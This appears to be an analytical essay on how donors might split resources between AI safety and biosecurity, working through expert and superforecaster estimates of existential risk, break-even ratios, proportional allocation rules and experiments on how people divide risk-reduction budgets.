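A low estimate of AI risk isn't enough reason to fund pandemic prevention instead, because the same person may also have a low estimate of pandemic risk. The superforecasters' estimate for AI is about 26 times lower than Ord's, but their estimate for pandemics is almost 280 times lower. They also disagree with Ord about how pandemics compare with nuclear war. Ord thinks engineered pandemics are 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, whereas the superforecasters think extinction from nuclear war is about six times as likely as extinction from pathogens.

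Sceptics often have general reasons for doubting that anything will kill everyone. In the tournament, the arguments against extinction from AI included the logistical difficulty and the millions of people who live in very remote places. Hadshar also lists the objection that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. These arguments apply at least as strongly to pandemics, since a pathogen cannot go looking for survivors as a hostile AI might. Participants gave no written reasons for their biological extinction forecasts, so general doubt about extinction is only a likely explanation for the gap.

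The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that participants who gave higher risk estimates for AI also gave higher ones, on average, for pandemics and nuclear weapons. If general pessimism multiplied a person's estimates for AI and pandemics by the same number, the required r under the log-odds rule would not change.

Doubts specifically about AI favour biosecurity. The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, calls predictions that AI will soon kill everyone irresponsible. Klainerman accepts that AI's recent results are impressive, but argues that they do not show it can invent new concepts or keep improving itself without people. Present systems pursue objectives that humans supply, and Klainerman expects humans to make the major advances in AI design for the foreseeable future.

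Klainerman's argument does not bear on whether a pandemic could end humanity's prospects. A reader who finds it convincing might lower p to 1% and keep Ord's 1 in 30 for b, and biosecurity would then do more than AI safety work at any r above 0.3. If advanced AI is also far off, the case for biosecurity is even stronger. But the argument may lower p less than Klainerman supposes, because an AI system would not need to invent a new branch of science, or improve itself without help, to take power from people.

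The tournament's organisers also asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, and the time of 100 new researchers, among various risks, which is close to the choice a donor faces. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share of each, even though the superforecasters thought AI was unlikely to cause extinction. When asked to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything, the superforecasters put nuclear war first and AI second in their final answers. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded at the margin. The allocations are consistent with a required r of 32 but don't confirm it, because the organisers didn't ask participants how effective they thought each kind of spending would be.

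### Sources that give only one number

In 2023, 2,778 people answered the largest survey of AI researchers, which covered only AI. Of these, 1,321 estimated the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large figures. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38% of respondents to the same survey saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

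Prominent individuals give higher estimates. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, spoke in 2023 of a 20% probability that AI turns out catastrophic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of something going very badly wrong on the scale of civilisation at 10–25%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks at above 80%, Yudkowsky at above 95% and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%.

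For each of these figures we can work out how likely an existential pandemic would have to be for the two fields to draw level:

| Estimate of AI risk | p | b needed, log-odds, r = 3 | b needed, log-odds, r = 5.5 | b needed, fixed share, r = 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, median | 5% | 1.7% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| AI researchers, mean | 16.2% | 5.4% | 2.9% | 3.4% |
| Bengio | 20% | 6.7% | 3.6% | 4.3% |
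| Hendrycks (at least) | 80% | 27% | 15% | 42% |
| Yudkowsky (at least) | 95% | 32% | 17% | 78% |
| Yampolskiy | 99.9% | 33% | 18% | 99% |

At an r of 5.5, the median AI researcher would need a b of only 0.9% to favour biosecurity, which is below the figures from Ord, the Oxford conference and the tournament's biorisk experts. At the mean, the required b is close to Ord's. Whether AI researchers' views favour biosecurity depends on whether one uses the median or the mean, and on what they think about pandemics. Researchers who shared the superforecasters' view of pandemics would favour AI safety at either value.

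For people who put the probability of AI catastrophe above 80%, every published estimate of b is far too low for biosecurity to do more than AI safety work. Many of them also expect advanced AI soon, so the pandemic risk needed to break even would have to be concentrated in the next few years. This comparison doesn't apply to people whose estimates are high because they believe further work can hardly change the outcome, since neither rule in the table then describes AI safety work.

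Other sources estimate only b. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated it in three ways, and Thorstad presents the results as expected catastrophes per century. The first method gives 0.5% to 2%, the second 0.00016% to 0.008%, and the third 0.005% to 0.014%. At an r of 5.5, the break-even p is between 3% and 11% by the first method and below 0.1% by the other two. For almost anyone who puts p between 0.1% and 3%, the result of the comparison therefore depends on which method is used. *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* describes even these estimates as poorly supported.

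### How far to trust the numbers

Nobody has a track record at predicting existential catastrophes, and track records on easier questions have so far been little help. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did much better than educated members of the public, but no better than simply assuming that nothing would change. The more accurate forecasters did not give systematically higher or lower estimates of existential risk.

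Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Across four such measures of progress, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts 24.6%. This is a reason to suspect that the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate is too low, because one of their main arguments was that sufficiently advanced AI might not arrive in time, but it doesn't show how dangerous such AI would be.

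In a follow-up question, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070 and to give the probability of human extinction by 2100. Using the answers as values of p would be a mistake, because they may reflect the question's wording more than any effect of AGI. The median superforecaster answered 1% and the median AI expert 6%. Hadshar presents this as a more than fourfold rise in the superforecasters' estimate of AI risk, from 0.225%. But the question, as Hadshar quotes it, did not mention the cause of extinction. In the main tournament, which made no assumption about AGI, the median estimates for extinction from all causes were also 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts.

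Critics also object that the respondents were atypical. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and about half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested that experts willing to spend months arguing about the end of the world are unusually open to strange ideas, and so to arguments for high risk. Another replied, in effect, that the superforecasters may not be the right benchmark either, since several forecasters and groups with outstanding recent records had given higher estimates for AI than the average superforecaster.

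Self-selection can have a large effect on estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that attendees at a Harvard discussion of AI existential risk gave a median estimate of about 50% before it began, ten times the AI researchers' median on a similar question. The paper attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend, and partly to differences in wording and answer format and to changes in AI since 2023.

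Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion did little to change the forecasts of either the specialists or the superforecasters. Some participants blamed the format, which they described as slow exchanges of written comments among mostly anonymous teammates, many of whom contributed little. One would have preferred calls to examine the underlying assumptions. The continued disagreement may reflect the difficulty of resolving it through written comments more than its depth.

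Estimates may depend more on how the question is asked than on who answers it. In the institute's survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds. One commenter asked whether experts' estimates for AI were also a product of the percentage format. An institute employee, replying in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among experts, most of whom already had settled views, and among superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities. The commenter agreed but pointed out that a much smaller effect could still change the estimates a thousandfold.

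Under the log-odds rule, even a thousandfold error would not affect the choice between AI safety and biosecurity if it applied equally to both probabilities, but an error that was larger for one risk than for the other would. For example, if the percentage format had inflated the experts' 1% for engineered pathogens tenfold and their 3% for AI only threefold, the required r would be 10.

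## From a break-even point to a division of resources

A break-even point compares the two fields only for the next unit of work, and it changes as their budgets change. If doublings are equally effective, the 2025 budgets of Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund ($380 million for AI safety and $68 million for biosecurity) put the break-even value of p at 19%. A donor who accepts Ord's figures estimates p at 10%, so they should choose biosecurity. But if biosecurity's budget rose to $127 million and AI safety's stayed the same, r would fall to 3 and the break-even point to 10%. The donor would then have no reason to prefer either field, and if biosecurity's budget rose further, AI safety would be the better choice.

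### The best split

As before, S is a field's budget and k is what each doubling takes off the log-odds of its catastrophe. Under the log-odds rule, the good done by the next dollar is proportional to p × k/S in AI safety and to b × k/S in biosecurity, each with its own k and S. If one of these is larger, moving a dollar to that field helps. No move helps once they are equal, which happens when

AI safety budget ÷ biosecurity budget = (p × k for AI safety) ÷ (b × k for biosecurity).

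Each field should therefore get resources in proportion to its risk times its effect per doubling. With equal effects, Ord's figures give a ratio of 3 to 1, or 75% for AI safety and 25% for biosecurity. The midpoints of Cotra's estimates, 25% and 2%, give about 93% and 7%. The share that biosecurity deserves also depends on how much a doubling achieves there:

| Estimates | Equal effect per doubling | Biosecurity's effect twice as large | Biosecurity's effect half as large |
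|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 25% | 40% | 14% |
| Cotra (midpoints) | 7% | 14% | 4% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 3% | 6% | 2% |

Biosecurity received 15% of the two funders' money in 2025. Assuming equal effects, Ord's figures imply that biosecurity should receive 25% of the total and AI safety 75%, so the next dollar should go to biosecurity. Cotra's midpoints, under the same assumption, imply that AI safety should receive both the larger total and the next dollar.

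Ord proposes a similar rule in *The Precipice*, the Principle of Proportionality. If several risks are equally tractable, or nobody knows which is more tractable, the world should spend on each in proportion to its contribution to total risk. *A critique of The Precipice* objects that Ord doesn't prove the principle, and that the Owen Cotton-Barratt article he credits for it offers it only as a conjecture. The derivation above proves it for equally tractable risks, provided returns are logarithmic and the log-odds rule holds. Ord's own view is close to the log-odds rule: a footnote in the book suggests that changing the odds of any risk by a given factor should take about the same resources. The fixed-share rule gives nearly the same answer, 76% and 24%.

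Ord adds that each person or group should help bring the world's spending closer to the ideal. A small donor therefore shouldn't copy the ideal split. Someone with $10,000 who accepts Ord's figures and assumes equal effects should give all of it to biosecurity. *Fund Causes Open Phil Underfunds (Instead of Your Most Preferred Causes)* gives donors the same advice, and suggests simplifying the problem by assuming that spending outside effective altruism has a negligible effect.

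The answer can depend on that assumption. If each dollar of general US health security spending counted as even 1% of a targeted dollar, biosecurity would have about 34% of the combined budget and, on Ord's figures, would be overfunded.

A large funder also has to account for how its own grants change the risk. On Ord's figures, the two fields balance when biosecurity's budget rises from $68 million to $127 million, an increase of $59 million. But if each doubling of the budget lowers the odds of a biological catastrophe by a tenth, b falls as funding grows, and the fields balance after an increase of only about $49 million.

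People can be divided in the same way. The forum post *A pseudo mathematical formulation of direct work choice* recommends splitting people between the two fields when AI risk is about three times biological risk, as in Ord's estimates, but not when it is around 100 times larger. Even then, the proportional rule gives biosecurity about 1% of people, or 13 if 1,300 people worked in the two fields. The next person should therefore almost certainly choose AI, but the last 13 people in biosecurity should stay there.

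### The cost of a wrong split

A moderately wrong split wastes little if returns are logarithmic. The waste can be measured by how much smaller a perfectly divided budget could be and still do the same good. With equal effects per doubling, and treating both risks as roughly constant, the results are:

| AI safety / biosecurity | Budget wasted on Ord's figures | Budget wasted on Cotra's midpoints |
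|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 12% | 35% |
| 75% / 25% | 0% | 10% |
| 85% / 15% (the two funders in 2025) | 3% | 3% |
| 93% / 7% | 14% | 0% |

The 2025 split is a good compromise for someone who can't choose between Ord's and Cotra's figures. On Ord's figures, the next dollar does nearly twice as much good in biosecurity as in AI safety, but this advantage shrinks as money moves and disappears at the best split, after only $44 million. The next dollar's advantage can therefore make the total gain from moving money seem larger than it is.

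### Why returns might be logarithmic

The proportional rule assumes that each doubling of a budget achieves about as much as the last. In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt explains why this might be true of a field made up of many different problems. Suppose their difficulty ranges smoothly over several orders of magnitude, hard problems are no more valuable on average than easy ones, and researchers solve the easiest first. The problems that need about 100 hours each then take ten times as much work in total as those that need about 10 hours, and are worth about the same. Each tenfold increase in resources therefore brings a similar benefit, and so does each doubling.

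Cotton-Barratt gets roughly the same result if researchers choose the problems that offer the most benefit for the resources they need, or if they know nothing about the problems and work on all of them at once. In one simulation of the latter case, a field has 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before. It solves 58 of them with 1,000 units of resources and 81 with 2,000. With logarithmic returns, this doubling of resources would halve the value of the next unit, but in the simulation that value falls only by a factor of 1.4. With 200 problems, it falls by a factor of 1.9. The simulation departs from logarithmic returns when the field is running out of problems, which Cotton-Barratt doubts happens often, since more work in a field usually raises new questions.

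The argument is weaker at the beginning of a field, and when one discovery is worth far more than the rest. If a single solution to alignment would remove most of the risk from AI, the argument may fit AI safety less well than biosecurity, which has separate projects on masks, buildings and detection.

One commenter on Thomas Kwa's *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* described logarithmic returns as essentially the default assumption when one knows nothing about a problem's structure. When Covid-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it. Raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because neither sum could pay to vaccinate billions of people, but raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion could have made a large difference. Another commenter looked into adapting to extreme heat and found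 no organisation to fund. A small budget can mean that the next dollar will do an unusual amount of good, or that there is nowhere to spend it.

### When people divide the money themselves

If returns are constant instead, the best plan often puts everything into one field. Elga and colleagues assume constant returns, and under their rule the next dollar goes to the risk with the lowest ratio of current survival chance to responsiveness. Responsiveness is how much that chance would rise if the whole budget went to that risk. Spending on a risk raises its ratio. Once the ratio matches the next lowest, the two risks should share the money equally until their ratios reach the third lowest, and so on.

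Suppose that humanity has a 20% chance of surviving one danger and a 30% chance of surviving another, and that the full budget could raise either chance by 30 percentage points. The best plan spends two-thirds of the budget on the first danger and the rest on the second, which raises both chances to 40% and the chance of surviving both dangers to 16%. Spending everything on the first gives 15%, and an even split gives 15.75%.

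At lower risks, a budget of ordinary size is too small for splitting it to be better than spending it all on one field. If the budget could reduce either of Ord's risks by two percentage points, the ratio would be 45 for AI and 48.3 for pandemics. Spending the whole budget on AI would raise its ratio only to 46, still below the ratio for pandemics, so all the money should go to AI safety. Multiplying the two chances of survival is therefore not enough to justify funding both fields, and the main reason to do so is diminishing returns.

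In the two experiments by Elga and colleagues, 2,072 American adults each got six of 120 such problems, and each problem involved three disasters. Participants in the first experiment divided their spending more evenly than the best plans did. Their plans averaged 1.03 on a measure of evenness that runs from 0 (everything spent on one disaster) to 1.10 (three equal shares), while the best plans averaged 0.83.

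The participants did respond to how much good the money would do. The researchers fitted a simple rule that gives one weight to a risk's responsiveness and another to the current chance of surviving it. The participants' weight for responsiveness was 2.39, not far below the 2.98 that best reproduced the optimal plans. Their weight for survival was only 0.97, compared with 3.63 for the optimal plans, so most of their error came from giving survival too little weight. They were not simply adding the chances of survival instead of multiplying them, because someone who did that would have spent everything on the most responsive disaster.

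The second experiment described spending as raising the chance of avoiding each disaster. The fitted weight for survival fell further, to 0.34 among the 797 participants who saw only the probabilities and to 0.40 among the 492 who also saw how many times higher spending would make each chance.

These participants were members of the public, and the researchers want to repeat the work with policymakers. Spreading money around is less of a mistake when returns diminish, but an even split between AI safety and biosecurity would still waste 12% of the budget if Ord's figures are right and 35% if Cotra's are.

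Vasco Grilo, the reader who told Elga that the effect is negligible for small risks, pointed out that the paper's sample problem is extreme. Its three disasters have probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, which leaves humanity less than a 0.08% chance of surviving all three. Grilo thinks the real chance of avoiding extinction in the near term is close to 100%.

Under the method in Elga's reply, reducing AI risk by one percentage point is worth 7% more than reducing biological risk by the same amount if we use Ord's figures, and 31% more if we use Cotra's midpoints. Grilo is right that Ord could ignore the 7% difference.

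*People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk* finds mistakes at much lower risks, of 2.5%, 5% and 10%. Participants played 100 rounds and lost their accumulated bonus if they drew the extinction outcome. This is consistent with Grilo's point about a single choice, because small risks add up over so many rounds. With an unreduced 2.5% risk in each round, a participant would have an 8% chance of surviving all 100.

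### When r is uncertain

Nobody knows r well enough to treat it as a single number. Suppose its median estimate is 1, there is a 90% chance that it lies between 0.1 and 10, and its logarithm follows a bell curve. This would be reasonable if each field's effect were uncertain by a factor of about five in either direction. Under the log-odds rule, biosecurity is the better choice when r exceeds p/b. The chance of this is about 22% if p/b is 3, as on Ord's figures, and under 1% if p/b is 30, roughly the superforecasters' ratio.

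Biosecurity can do more good on average even though it has only a 22% chance of turning out better. Suppose an AI grant would certainly do 3 units of good, while a biosecurity grant has an 80% chance of doing 1 unit and a 20% chance of doing 15. The biosecurity grant will probably do less good, but it does 3.8 units on average. A funder who makes many such choices will do more good by choosing biosecurity every time.

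The average value of r is no better as a guide. With this distribution, the averages of r and 1/r are both about 2.7, so the first makes biosecurity work look 2.7 times as effective as AI safety work, and the second makes AI safety work look 2.7 times as effective as biosecurity work. *1/E(X) is not E(1/X)* describes the same problem in cost-effectiveness estimates, where the average of a ratio and the average of its inverse can support opposite conclusions.

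The correct method is to calculate the expected gain from each grant separately and then divide one by the other. Stinnett and Paltiel (1997), in *Estimating CE Ratios under Second-order Uncertainty*, argue the same for medical treatments, on the grounds that the ratio of the means follows directly from the foundations of cost-effectiveness analysis. Averaging the ratios instead can produce a large error, as an example in *Probability distributions of Cost-Effectiveness can be misleading* shows. A $10,000 programme is equally likely to save 1, 100 or 199 lives. It saves 100 on average, so a funder who runs many such programmes will pay about $100 per life. Averaging the cost per life across the three outcomes gives nearly $3,400, because the worst outcome costs $10,000 per life.

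For AI safety and biosecurity, the ratio of expected gains depends on which field the uncertainty belongs to. The distribution of r is the same in every row of this table:

| Source of the uncertainty | Expected effect of biosecurity ÷ expected effect of AI safety | AI's expected good ÷ biosecurity's, p/b = 3 | AI's expected good ÷ biosecurity's, p/b = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity only | 2.7 | 1.1 | 11 |
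| Both fields equally | 1 | 3 | 30 |
| AI safety only | 0.38 | 8 | 80 |

Uncertainty about a field's effect raises its expected effect if the median stays the same, because the effect can be many times larger than the median but can't fall below zero. If p/b were 2.4, as in the 2008 Oxford survey, and all the uncertainty were about biosecurity, biosecurity would have the larger expected effect despite having only a 27% chance of doing more than AI safety work.

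This limits Ord's principle in cases where nobody knows which risk is more tractable. Spending in proportion to risk is right if people are equally ignorant about both fields. If the distribution describes the relative effect of a doubling, and only biosecurity's effect is uncertain, the best split on Ord's figures is about 53% for AI safety and 47% for biosecurity. If only AI safety's effect is uncertain, the best split is 89% for AI safety and 11% for biosecurity.

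The effect of AI safety work is probably more uncertain than that of pandemic prevention, but that doesn't necessarily favour AI safety. *A critique of The Precipice* argues that our poor understanding of AI risk is a reason to expect less from work on it. If so, the median estimate of the work's effect falls as the range widens, and the expected effect could fall too.

Very wide ranges also need care because extreme values can dominate the average. If r had a 90% chance of lying between 0.01 and 100, its average would be 50 times its median, mostly because of values that few people would defend if asked directly. No grant can remove more than the whole of a risk, so a funder should check whether the top of the range implies that one would. Kwa's argument that most problems lie within a factor of ten of a typical one also gives some reason to cut off the tail.

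Jonas Moss's *A model about the effect of total existential risk on career choice* compares careers by how much each would multiply humanity's chance of survival. In Moss's example, the risk from AI is 90% and the risk from biology is 10%, so a person would have to remove nine times as many percentage points of risk in biosecurity as in AI safety to justify choosing biosecurity. Moss shows that the method still works when uncertain risks and effects are replaced with their averages, provided they are independent. A reader doubted that they are, since some uncertainties, such as whether civilisation could recover from a collapse, affect several risks at once. Moss thought that uncertainty about AI and uncertainty about pandemics were probably unrelated.

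Research on r could itself be valuable. *A critique of The Precipice* complains that Ord never calculates whether the next hour should go to reducing risks or to comparing them. Suppose both fields are equally uncertain, returns are constant, and a funder with $1 billion could learn r exactly before choosing a field. This knowledge would be worth about as much as another $520 million if p/b were 1, nearly $90 million if it were 3, and about $500,000 if it were 30.
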